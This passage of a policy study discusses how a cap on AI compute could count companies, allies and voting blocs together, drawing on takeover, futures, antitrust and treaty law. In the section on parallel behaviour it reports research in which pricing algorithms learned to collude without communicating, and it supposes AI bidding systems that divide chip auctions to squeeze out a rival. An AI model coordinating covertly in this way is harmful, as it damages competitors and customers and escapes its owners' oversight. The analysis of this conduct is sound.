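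The Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2022/6* (2022) lists relationships in which the Panel presumes that people are acting in concert, including those between a company and its directors, and between two companies if one holds at least 30% of the other's share capital. Akin Gump's *Amendments to Concert Party Presumptions in the Takeover Code* notes that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the parties.

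The Panel treats votes differently from purely financial stakes when it follows a chain of companies. If X has 40% of Y's votes and Y has 40% of Z's, the Panel presumes that all three act together. If neither stake carries votes, X's indirect interest in Z is 40% of 40%, or 16%, which is too small for the Panel to presume that X and Z act together.

A shared director is weaker evidence that two companies act together. The Panel presumes that directors act in concert with each company whose board they sit on, but its list of presumptions doesn't include companies linked only by a shared director.

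The Takeover Panel doesn't normally treat shareholders as acting in concert just because they vote the same way on a resolution. But it does normally presume they are acting in concert if they threaten to call a meeting to take control of the board. Giving a majority of the seats to people with significant ties to the shareholders usually counts as taking control, while replacing one director usually doesn't.

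A power cap should not copy the Code's treatment of newly formed groups. If several shareholders already hold 30% between them when they first come together, the Panel normally doesn't require an offer until one of them buys more shares. Two companies with 15% and 14% of the world's compute could exceed a 25% cap together without buying any chips, so a cap has to apply as soon as they form a group.

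### Limits on futures positions

American futures rules are the closest of the three to a power cap, because they forbid holdings above a set size. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader may hold, partly to prevent anyone from cornering a market. Its *Limits on Positions* (2017) set the limit for corn at 33,000 contracts, with 600 allowed in the contract closest to delivery. The agency has since raised both figures.

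A trader's total includes the positions in any account whose trading it controls or in which it owns at least 10%. It also includes the positions of anyone the trader acts with under an express or implied agreement. As with the American pollock rule, a 10% stake adds the whole position. A company that held 20,000 corn contracts and owned a tenth of another company that held 15,000 would have had a total of 35,000, over the 2017 limit.

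An owner can avoid this by showing that the two businesses trade independently. Under the 2017 text, they had to meet five conditions:

- Neither knows the other's trading decisions.
- They use trading systems that they developed separately.
- Written procedures and separate premises prevent each from seeing the other's trades.
- They share no employees who control trading decisions.
- Their risk-management systems don't reveal one business's trades or strategy to the people who make the other's trading decisions.

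A senior officer also had to certify to the CFTC that the businesses met the conditions.

The exemption had no upper limit on ownership, so even a parent that owned 100% of a subsidiary could qualify. This is reasonable for futures, where the main danger is that two accounts will trade together now. A power cap also has to consider what an owner could do later, and a parent can end the separation between itself and its subsidiary with a single order. An authority could offer a similar exemption to minority investors but should refuse it to anyone with control.

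The table compares what each system accepts as proof.

| Evidence | US shareholder groups | UK concert parties | US futures limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement to act together | Enough | Enough if it concerns control of the company | Enough |
| Understanding inferred from conduct | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Shared directors or staff | One circumstance among others | Links a director to each company, but not the companies to each other | Shared trading staff rule out the independence exemption |
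| Ownership link | One circumstance among others | Presumption at 30% | Adds the whole position at 10%, unless exempt |
| Parallel behaviour alone | Not enough | Normally not enough | Not enough if the traders are unrelated |

The futures rules make a partial exception for parallel behaviour. A person who holds or controls positions in several accounts with substantially identical strategies must add those positions together, even if the independence exemption would otherwise apply. This prevents one investor from spreading a single strategy across many funds, but it doesn't combine the positions of two unrelated investors who happen to trade alike.

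### Parallel behaviour, with and without AI

Parallel behaviour is weak evidence of coordination because companies that face the same facts often make the same choice. If demand for AI rises sharply, every cloud company may order more chips in the same week. In the antitrust case *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not support a claim of conspiracy. Courts also look for other evidence, such as a decision that would hurt a company unless its competitors did the same. One cloud company might turn away a profitable customer for its own reasons, but if three do so in the same month, an agreement becomes more likely.

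Companies can also accommodate one another without discussing it. The SEC (2023) considered one example, in which an investor bets on a share price through a bank. The bank may buy the shares to cover its own risk, and vote them as the investor would like to keep the investor's business. Opponents of a proposed rule against this said that banks don't consult their clients on such votes, and one said the SEC had no evidence of an actual problem. The SEC issued guidance instead of adopting the rule.

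AI systems may make it much easier for companies to coordinate without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, though they couldn't exchange messages and nobody instructed them to cooperate. If one cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. Real markets are less orderly, and the programs needed a very long training period, so we can't infer from the experiment how often such coordination occurs in practice.

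Suppose the companies with 15% and 14% of the world's compute each let an AI system bid for chips. Each system learns to stay out of the other's auctions, and both learn to outbid a smaller rival. The owners have never spoken to each other, but the rival is no better off than if they had made a secret deal. Under the three sets of rules above, the owners probably aren't acting in concert, because no person has agreed to anything or reached an understanding.

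An authority still shouldn't add the two companies together immediately, because neither owner can direct the other's chips, and systems that divide up auctions may not cooperate on anything else. But it also shouldn't close the case merely because there are no messages. If the authority has access to the systems, it can test them in ways it can't test executives. For example, it could run a copy of one system against altered records of the other's bids to see whether the copy gives up profitable auctions only when the records show the other doing the same.

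If the tests confirm coordination, the authority could tell both owners and give them time to change their systems. Owners who then left the systems running would be knowingly choosing to benefit from the coordination, so the authority could reasonably infer an understanding between them. This would extend existing law only slightly, since the SEC already treats an investor and those who act on its tip as a group, even without an agreement.

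Two companies should not count as a bloc just because they use the same AI model. Thousands of companies use models from the same few developers, and they may behave alike because the models do. The case for counting two companies as a bloc is stronger if one vendor runs both companies' bidding systems and uses one client's private data to advise the other.

### Overlapping investors

An investor with shares in two competitors may prefer them to compete less, since a sale one wins from the other adds little to the investor's combined profit. This is only a partial case of acting together, because the companies may have no agreement and the investor may never instruct them. Economists have tried to measure the effect by adjusting a standard index of market concentration.

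The ordinary Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared market shares, in percentage points. Two firms with half the market each score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The *modified Herfindahl index* (MHHI) adds a term for every pair of firms with overlapping owners:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Here sⱼ is firm j's market share, βᵢⱼ is the fraction of j's profits that belongs to investor i, and γᵢⱼ is the weight that j's managers give to i's interests. Researchers often set γ equal to the investor's percentage of the shares. The final fraction measures how much firm j's managers care about firm k's profits compared with their own firm's.

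Suppose one investor owns 20% of both firms and all the other holders are tiny. The investor contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The other holders contribute almost nothing, because the square of a tiny number is far tinier still. The fraction is therefore about 1, and the index rises to

5,000 + 2 × (50 × 50 × 1) = 10,000

which is the score of a monopoly, although the investor owns only a fifth of each firm. The result depends heavily on who owns the other 80%. The next table assumes that none of the other holders has shares in both firms.

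| Holders of the other 80% of each firm | Fraction | MHHI |
|---|---|---|
| Countless tiny holders | 1 | 10,000 |
| 80 holders with 1% each | 0.83 | 9,167 |
| Four holders with 20% each | 0.20 | 6,000 |
| One holder with 80% | 0.06 | 5,294 |

Even an investor with 2% of each firm would push the index to 10,000 if all the other holders were small enough. The formula in effect assumes that managers ignore scattered shareholders and serve the one large investor. In practice, small shareholders can vote together, and managers have their own aims.

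The best-known evidence comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that overlapping ownership raised ticket prices on the average US route by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The first study's index combines ownership with market shares, and they found that its link with prices came from the market shares. This is a serious objection because market shares and prices affect each other regardless of who owns the airlines. They also found that the result was sensitive to how much control researchers assume shareholders keep when an airline is bankrupt.

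The original study also drew evidence from BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a competitor, Barclays Global Investors, which increased the overlap on some routes more than others for reasons unrelated to air travel. Azar and his co-authors found that prices rose more on the routes where the purchase should have increased overlap most. Economists still disagree about whether the effect exists and, if it does, how large it is.

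Even if the higher estimates are right, the MHHI measures companies' incentives to compete, not anyone's ability to direct their resources. A power cap should not count two companies as one group just because the MHHI is high. An authority could use the index to decide which investors to question, then look for evidence that they told both companies what to do.

### Companies behind several AI developers

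The largest cloud companies now hold stakes in several competing AI developers. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic. It also owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, in which it had completed a $50 billion investment by the end of July 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google owns DeepMind and 13.4% of Anthropic. Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, though later share sales at OpenAI have probably reduced its 27% stake there. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by EconoTimes, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

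Suppose an authority links any two of these companies if one owns at least a set share of the other, and treats all companies connected by a chain of links as one group. Which companies are grouped together then depends almost entirely on the share the authority chooses.

| Stake that creates a link | Linked companies | Blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all separate |
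| 10% | Amazon and Anthropic; Google and Anthropic; Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon, Google and Anthropic in one; Microsoft and OpenAI in another |
| About 5% | The same, plus Amazon and OpenAI | All five in one |

According to Stead and Hobbs, the three cloud companies in that last bloc control over two-thirds of global AI compute. Yet they compete hard for the same customers, and none can give the others orders. The futures rule avoids part of this problem because it adds a company's positions to its investor's total, but not the reverse. At a 10% threshold, Anthropic's compute would count toward both Amazon and Google, but Google's would not count toward Amazon. A power cap should work the same way, but with control as the test instead of a 10% stake. It should count two investors as one group only if there is evidence of an agreement or understanding between them.

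Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic could still affect competition. Suppose a price cut on Amazon's own AI models would earn it $20 million and cost Anthropic $150 million in profit. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so it would bear about $22 million of that loss and would do better not to cut the price. This incentive may concern competition authorities, but it does not give Amazon control over Anthropic's chips.

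A common supplier could also coordinate developers by passing information between them, as the bank in *Augenbaum* allegedly did between the funds. Cloud companies know how much capacity each tenant has ordered. They may also know who buys the tenants' models, because their marketplaces bill the customers. According to EconoTimes, marketplace sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025.

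As Anthropic's landlord, Amazon necessarily learns about some of Anthropic's decisions, so it couldn't meet the first condition of the futures exemption. A more practical condition for a power cap would be that this information never reaches the people who plan Amazon's own models or manage its stake in OpenAI. If it did, the authority should check whether Amazon or OpenAI changed its plans as a result, and whether Anthropic had agreed to share the information.

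## Decide when an allied or dependent state counts

A state can add to its power through an ally, a client government or a foreign militia. International courts have had to decide when such a party acts for the state, and two of them have disagreed about how much control the state must have over it.

### Effective control and overall control

The general rule is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which a UN commission of lawyers completed in 2001. It treats a group's conduct as a state's if the group acted on that state's instructions or under its "direction or control", but it does not define control.

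The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, set a strict test in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom the Americans paid, armed and trained. The court held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' crimes only if it had *effective control* of the operations in which they committed them. It applied the same test in 2007 to Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, which included the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men in 1995. The International Court of Justice (2007) explained that a claimant has to prove instructions or control for each operation, not just over the group's activities in general.

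A group can also count as part of a state if it depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. Everything the group does then counts as an act of the state. The Bosnian Serb army did not meet this test, although Belgrade paid some of its officers and the army needed Belgrade's support for its most important operations. Its leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, and the court took this as evidence of a "qualified, but real, margin of independence".

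The UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It required only that a state have *overall control* of an organised armed group. According to the rulings collected in IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a state has overall control if it finances and equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The state doesn't have to choose targets or order each operation, but money, weapons and training alone are not enough. In 2001 the tribunal added that a group under overall control may choose its own tactics, as long as it shares a strategy with the state.

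The ICJ rejected the looser "overall control" test in 2007. It reasoned that a state answers only for its own conduct, and that the test stretches the link between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". Cassese, who had helped write the test as a judge in the Tadić appeal, defended it in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007).

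If the dependent party is itself a state, Article 17 applies instead. Under this article, set out in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act is responsible for it if the directing state knows the circumstances and would itself have broken the law by doing the same thing.

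### Blame for acts and standing capability

All these rules assign blame for past events, while a power cap concerns what an actor could do in the future. Suppose an ally's data centre has so far trained only weather models. It has carried out no operation that a foreign government could have directed, so the effective-control test does not apply, even if that government could take over the machines with a phone call.

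A finding that a state is responsible for particular acts is also hard to turn into a total for its power. If a state directed three of a militia's ten operations last year, it is responsible for those three under the effective-control test. But an authority measuring the state's military strength still has to decide whether to add all 5,000 of the militia's fighters, 30% of them or none.

When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so serious. That reason for strictness applies less to a cap, since adding an ally's chips to a state's total doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. It can still be unfair, because the state may have to give up some of its own chips to stay under the cap when the total includes chips it can't use.

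The court noted that the involvement needed to make a war international could differ from the involvement needed to make a state responsible for a particular crime. A power cap can likewise have its own test. Overall control is the better starting point because it describes a continuing relationship with an organised body and excludes mere supply. If the United States sold chips to an ally, the sale alone would not make the ally's computers count toward the US share. But helping to coordinate plans is too little for full attribution, since every working alliance does that.

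The Bosnia judgment also supports treating influence separately from control. According to the *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the International Court of Justice did not attribute the massacre to Serbia, but found that Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Genocide Convention and had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing with that influence. Belgrade claimed to have been powerless, but the court found this hard to reconcile with Belgrade's close ties to the Bosnian Serb army. An authority enforcing a cap should be just as sceptical when a patron denies having any influence over its client.

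### The British Empire's single total

Arms treaties are closer to a power cap, because they limit what states have rather than what they have done. In the main examples, negotiators named the parties that would count together instead of writing a general test of control.

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, the largest warships other than aircraft carriers. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allows 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India sent their own delegates, and Britain's chief delegate signed separately for South Africa, but none of the five had its own tonnage allowance, and their ships counted toward the Empire's total.

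The Washington Naval Treaty set a single total for the British Empire's capital ships, and Australia lost its only battlecruiser as a result. The Empire's list of ships to scrap, in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, included the *Australia* and the *New Zealand*. Australia's navy sank the *Australia*, its flagship, off Sydney in April 1924, despite protests around the country. The Royal Australian Navy's *The Washington Naval Conference and Australia’s Regional Security* notes that the ship might have been scrapped anyway because modernising it would have been expensive. But the treaty left Britain with 22 capital ships and Australia with none. When several states share a total, the strongest is likely to have the most say in whose assets are given up.

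The treaty counted Britain and Japan separately, although they had been allies since 1902. Their combined allowance was 840,000 tons, or 49% of the five powers' total, compared with 31% for the United States. The American government feared that the alliance could draw Britain into a war against it. The negotiators replaced the alliance with a looser pact that also included the United States and France, rather than adding the two fleets together.

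Other clauses blocked some ways of keeping ships under another flag. No party could give or sell a warship to a foreign navy, and the size limits also covered ships that a party's shipyards built for other countries. A party at war could not seize and use a warship it was building for another country. Similar clauses in a cap on compute could stop a state near the limit from transferring chips to a friendly government, or from hosting a foreign customer's data centre and taking it over in a crisis.

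### Two groups of states in Europe

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023). No single state could have more than about a third of all the weapons in the treaty area. For tanks, that was about 13,300 of the 40,000 allowed, so the Soviet Union could have up to about two-thirds of its alliance's allowance and had to leave the rest to its allies.

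Each tank therefore counted toward two totals, its owner's and its group's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* explains that the treaty generally counted weapons even if a state did not consider the organisation holding them part of its armed forces. A state could not avoid the limits just by giving its tanks to the police, although internal security forces could hold up to 1,000 armoured infantry fighting vehicles that did not count toward the limits.

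The two groups soon stopped matching the actual alliances. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty came into force, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, but under the treaty their tanks still counted in the same group as Russia's.

Later in 1999 the parties signed an amended version, which the OSCE's text links to "political developments in Europe". It replaced the groups with two kinds of national limit, one on a country's own weapons and the other on all the tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles on its territory, including those of foreign forces. It never took effect, because NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023, and most NATO members then suspended it too, according to doc.surf's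 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

A list of blocs in an AI treaty could go out of date just as quickly. Naming each bloc's members avoids years of argument about who controls whom, but the treaty would need a procedure for moving a state from one bloc to another, preferably without giving any single party a veto.

### British and French missiles

Moscow has long argued that Britain's and France's nuclear weapons should be counted with America's. It pressed this demand in talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, but dropped it before signing the 1987 treaty that banned those missiles. Later treaties on long-range weapons also left out the British and French forces.

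The last of these, New START, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. Britain and France together had roughly 400 deployed warheads in 2025. If those had counted toward the American limit, the United States could have deployed only about 1,150 of its own.

New START expired in February 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China.

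Russia still demands that the nuclear forces of US allies be counted. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks with the United States could not ignore European nuclear forces, above all Britain's and France's, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026). *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии* (Aleshin, 2026) quotes a senior Russian senator, Alexei Meshkov, who on 4 December called the demand fair and said that any new round of reductions would have to count the West's total nuclear potential.

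No negotiations are under way that could settle the matter. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue.

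Russia has a reasonable case for counting British and French warheads with American ones, because the three countries have promised to defend one another and Russian planners must prepare to face them all. But an American president can't order a British or French launch. And if friendly countries' arsenals should count together, the United States could ask to add China's 600 or more warheads to Russia's.

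### An American-run data centre in the Gulf

Under the American chip rule of January 2025, since rescinded, chips that a vetted American cloud company placed in a second-tier country, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), counted toward the company's 7% limit for that country, not toward the country's own allowance of about 50,000 H100s. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 140,000 of them in the UAE, nearly three times as many as the country could import for itself. In effect, the rule counted an American-run data centre as the company's and treated the host country as a security risk.

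The tiers did not follow America's alliances closely. The top tier included Ireland, which is neutral, but not Poland, which belongs to NATO.

The United States has since dealt with Gulf states individually. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced that it would build Stargate UAE, a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. News reports that month described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The approval G42 received in November 2025 was much smaller, for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

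The larger figure is still useful for comparing rules. At roughly 2.5 H100s per chip, 500,000 chips would equal 1.25 million H100s, or about 6% of the 20 million that companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Suppose American companies also rent half of G42's chips, and the cap applies to each country's total compute, including that of its companies.

| What decides the count | Added to the US total | Added to the UAE total |
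|---|---|---|
| Location | 0% | 6.3% |
| Owner's headquarters | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| User's headquarters | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Owner's or user's headquarters, with overlap | 5.6% | 1.3% |

Under the last rule, a data centre that G42 owns and OpenAI uses counts toward both the UAE and the United States. The choice of rule hardly matters for the United States, which already has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. But the UAE's share differs fivefold depending on whether the authority counts by location or by ownership.

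Location still matters because the Emirati government has leverage over any machines it could seize. A second ceiling, following the amended European treaty, could limit this kind of leverage by capping the compute on one country's territory, whoever owns it.

The UAE depends on American chips and goodwill, and the table leaves open whether its own 1.3% should therefore also count toward the United States.

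### Four tests for an ally

The simplest test is whether two states have promised to defend each other. Governments publish most of their defence treaties, so the authority could do much of this count from public records. But a state can promise to defend another without agreeing to obey it. Under NATO's treaty, each member must respond to an attack on another, but only with "such action as it deems necessary". Under this test, all 32 members would share one total, including Iceland, which has no army. The test would also miss clients without a treaty, such as the UAE, which had no mutual-defence treaty with the United States when G42 made its deal with OpenAI.

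*Joint command* is better evidence, because it shows that one person can direct both states' resources. It also lets the authority count only what is under that command. If an ally puts a third of its chips into a shared cluster with an American director, the authority can reasonably add that third to the American total and leave out the rest. But allies can set up a joint command very quickly. Australia put its fleet under the British Admiralty within a week of the outbreak of war in 1914. The authority should therefore count planned transfers in advance if the stronger state can trigger them alone, but not if the ally would have to consent at the time.

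A third test is whether the patron can switch off the ally's systems. According to the Associated Press, disruptions in satellite support for Ukraine's drones weakened the country during the war. The provider of such a service may be able to ground the drones but can't fly them, so the power to switch systems off falls under the separate limit on leverage. If the patron's access also lets it give the systems new tasks, it counts as a user.

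The fourth test, *inability to refuse*, comes closest to what control means for companies. An ally meets it if its government could not survive refusing the patron's orders. Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet troops crushed the uprising there and replaced the government. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and Turkey remained in NATO. By this test, Hungary's army counted toward the Soviet total after 1956, while Turkey's did not count toward the American one. An army that obeys only under occupation may be worth less than its size suggests, but an unwilling ally's computer chips run as fast as a willing ally's.

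The test is harder to apply to an ally that never has a reason to refuse. The evidence on the UAE is mixed, but it seems to have bargained with the United States more than obeyed it. Under American pressure, G42 said that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and promised to phase out Chinese equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, and in the same year the UAE joined BRICS, which includes China and Russia.

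The entries below are judgements about whether each case meets each test.

| Resource and possible patron | Promise of defence | Joint command | Patron can switch it off | Owner can't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominions' ships in 1922, Britain | Yes, in practice | Likely in a major war | Partly, through supplies and repairs | No |
| British missiles, United States | Yes | Partly, through NATO planning | Only over years, by ending technical support | No |
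| French missiles, United States | Yes | No | No | No |
| The UAE's own chips, United States | No treaty in 2025 | No | Partly, through new chips and servicing | Probably not |

The first row shows how much a negotiated list can differ from a test of control. In September 1922, seven months after the naval treaty, Canada declined to commit troops in advance to a possible British war with Turkey. The treaty counted the Dominions' ships in full even though the Dominions could refuse Britain. The other powers had good reason to expect the Dominions to join Britain in a large war, since they had done so from 1914 to 1918.

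A power cap will probably need more than one of these tests. The authority could use defence treaties to decide which relationships to examine, count jointly commanded resources toward whoever commands them, and reserve full attribution for allies that can't refuse. None of the last three rows would then lead to full attribution, so the authority would reject Russia's demand to count the British and French missiles as American. Russia could still ask for a lower American limit in compensation, but that would be a negotiation about the level of the cap rather than about attribution.

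### Alliances of weak states

Counting allies together can punish weak states for defending one another. Suppose the cap is 25%, one country has 24% of the world's compute, and five neighbours have 6% each. If the five sign a defence treaty and the authority adds their shares, they have 30% and must give up a sixth of their chips. The large country keeps all of its chips, so a cap meant to prevent domination would weaken the only group able to resist that country.

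The inability-to-refuse test avoids most of this harm. If each of the five states can refuse the others, no state controls the combined 30%, so each counts only for its own 6%. If one of them can give orders to the other four, that state should be counted as holding the whole 30%, even if it calls the arrangement an alliance of equals.

Exempting alliances because they are called defensive would be much less reliable. The Warsaw Pact's founding treaty also committed its members to help each other against armed attack, yet in 1968 the Soviet Union and four other members invaded Czechoslovakia, a fellow member.

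The rule could also set a higher ceiling for alliances than for single states, as the 1990 treaty did. With a limit of 25% for one state and 40% for an alliance, the five neighbours could keep all their chips. A dominant member could not use the higher ceiling for itself, because any ally it controlled would still count toward its own 25%. But the 1990 treaty had only two groups, which were meant to balance each other. With one large alliance and many unaligned countries, a 40% ceiling may do little to protect the countries outside the alliance.

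Weak states could also keep their resources separate in peacetime and pool them only when attacked. The 1922 treaty let a party suspend most of its obligations during a war that "in its opinion" affected its naval defence. A powerful state could abuse such a clause, since each party decides for itself when it applies. An AI alliance that began pooling compute only after an attack might also be too late.

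These replies assume that the allies are weak, but a coalition of the strongest states can also call itself defensive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note its author describes as work in progress, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became a de facto world government. It argues that this possibility strengthens the case for putting a coalition of democracies in charge instead of one country, partly because if one member's government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But such a coalition would also have more hard power than any single country and might include the whole AI chip supply chain, which would make it harder for countries outside it to demand a share of control.

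If every member of that coalition could refuse the others, their joint project might run most of the world's compute without violating a cap that counted only states. The authority should treat a project with its own governing board as a separate actor and count toward its total all the compute the board directs. A plain defence treaty creates no such board, so the five neighbours would be unaffected. Each member government's share of the project's power would depend largely on how the board divides its votes.

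## Work out how much power a bloc has

A member's share of the votes on a board can be a poor guide to its power. In the council of the original European Economic Community, Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 votes, and a decision needed 12. Every other member had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference. Luxembourg therefore had no influence, as Petróczy (2025) notes in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*.

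### Counting decisive votes

Political scientists often measure voting power by how often a member's vote decides the outcome. A member is *critical* to a winning group if the group would lose without it. The *Banzhaf index* counts the winning groups to which a member is critical, ηᵢ, and divides by the total for all members:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / Σⱼ ηⱼ

The *Shapley–Shubik index* imagines the members joining a group one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one member's arrival brings the group up to the number of votes it needs. With n members there are n! orders, so

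φᵢ = (number of orders in which i is the deciding member) / n!

Each index adds up to 100% across the members. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argue in *Annexations and Alliances* that Banzhaf's approach measures influence over a decision that affects everyone, while Shapley–Shubik measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Banzhaf therefore suits a vote on what values to give an AI system, and Shapley–Shubik suits a vote on who gets its profits.

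The threshold for a decision can matter as much as the votes. On the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United States has 16.49% of the votes. Petróczy calculates that its share of power on the Banzhaf index is 23.26% when a simple majority decides, but 2.91% when a decision needs 85% of the votes. Japan also has 2.91% at that threshold, with only 6.14% of the votes, even though the United States can block such a decision alone and Japan can't. The index barely reflects this difference because, when almost everyone has to agree, almost every large member is critical about equally often.

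### Forethought's voting rule

Forethought's January 2026 proposal for an international AGI project gives the United States 52% of the votes. Eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15%, which leaves 33% for everyone else. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they are precise enough to calculate with. Suppose first that the eight vote as one bloc and everyone else votes as another.

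Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States can pass or block these alone, so it has all the power by either index.

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes. Three groups can reach that:

- the United States and the other founders, with 67%
- the United States and everyone else, with 85%
- all three, with 100%

The United States is critical to all three groups. The other founders are critical only to the first group, and everyone else only to the second. The Banzhaf index therefore gives the United States 3/5 of the power and the other two blocs 1/5 each. For Shapley–Shubik, there are six orders. The United States decides in the four where it comes second or third, and each of the other blocs decides in the one where it comes second after the United States. The Shapley–Shubik shares are therefore 2/3 for the United States and 1/6 for each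 of the other blocs.

The other founders thus have as much power as a bloc with more than twice their votes. But if they had 14% of the votes instead of 15%, they and the United States would fall short of two thirds, and the founders would have no power.

The proposal also requires two thirds of the nine founding members, or six, to agree to a major decision. If the eight founders other than the United States vote together, they and the United States need each other's agreement but no one else's, so the 33% bloc has no power.

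| Rule | Index | United States | Other founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Either | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds of votes | Banzhaf | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| | Shapley–Shubik | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Two thirds of votes and six founders; other founders vote together | Either | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two thirds of votes and six founders; other founders vote separately | Banzhaf | 20% | 61% in total | 19% |
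| | Shapley–Shubik | 34% | 42% in total | 23% |

The last two rows assume that each of the eight founders has more than a third of a percentage point of the votes. To reach two thirds of the votes, the United States then needs at least five of them, and it also needs the 33% bloc unless all eight agree. So if an authority wrongly treats the eight as a bloc, it will also get everyone else's power wrong. The 61% is misleading because it adds up eight separate shares, each less than 8%, that nobody directs together.

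The founder condition is in the proposal's main text but missing from the draft treaty in its appendix. The omission matters most at the start. The project would sell 23% of its equity in stages, and equity held by companies would carry no votes. If only equity with votes counts, the United States would begin with at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, it could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

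The proposal draws on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), but important decisions needed 12.5 points more. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points together, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days, which stopped the Europeans from blocking them permanently. If the Europeans voted as one bloc and the other three allies as another, the lower requirement cut the Europeans' Banzhaf power from a half to a fifth, although they kept all their votes.

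Intelsat later capped voting power. The treaty text in *Article IX*, from Japan's space agency JAXA, bars any governor from casting more than 40% of the votes and divides the excess equally among the others. The cap alone would not have ended the American veto, because the other governors' 60% fell short of the two thirds required for substantive decisions. But the treaty also let all but three of the governors pass a decision, regardless of their share of the votes.

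### Splitting one member into two

An actor near a cap on compute can gain by splitting in two. On a voting board, splitting can raise or lower an actor's measured power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which three members have 2 votes each and one splits into two members with 1 vote each.

| Votes needed | Shapley–Shubik power before | After, both halves together | Reason |
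|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Each half now has its own veto |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | Either half can replace the other, so neither has a veto |
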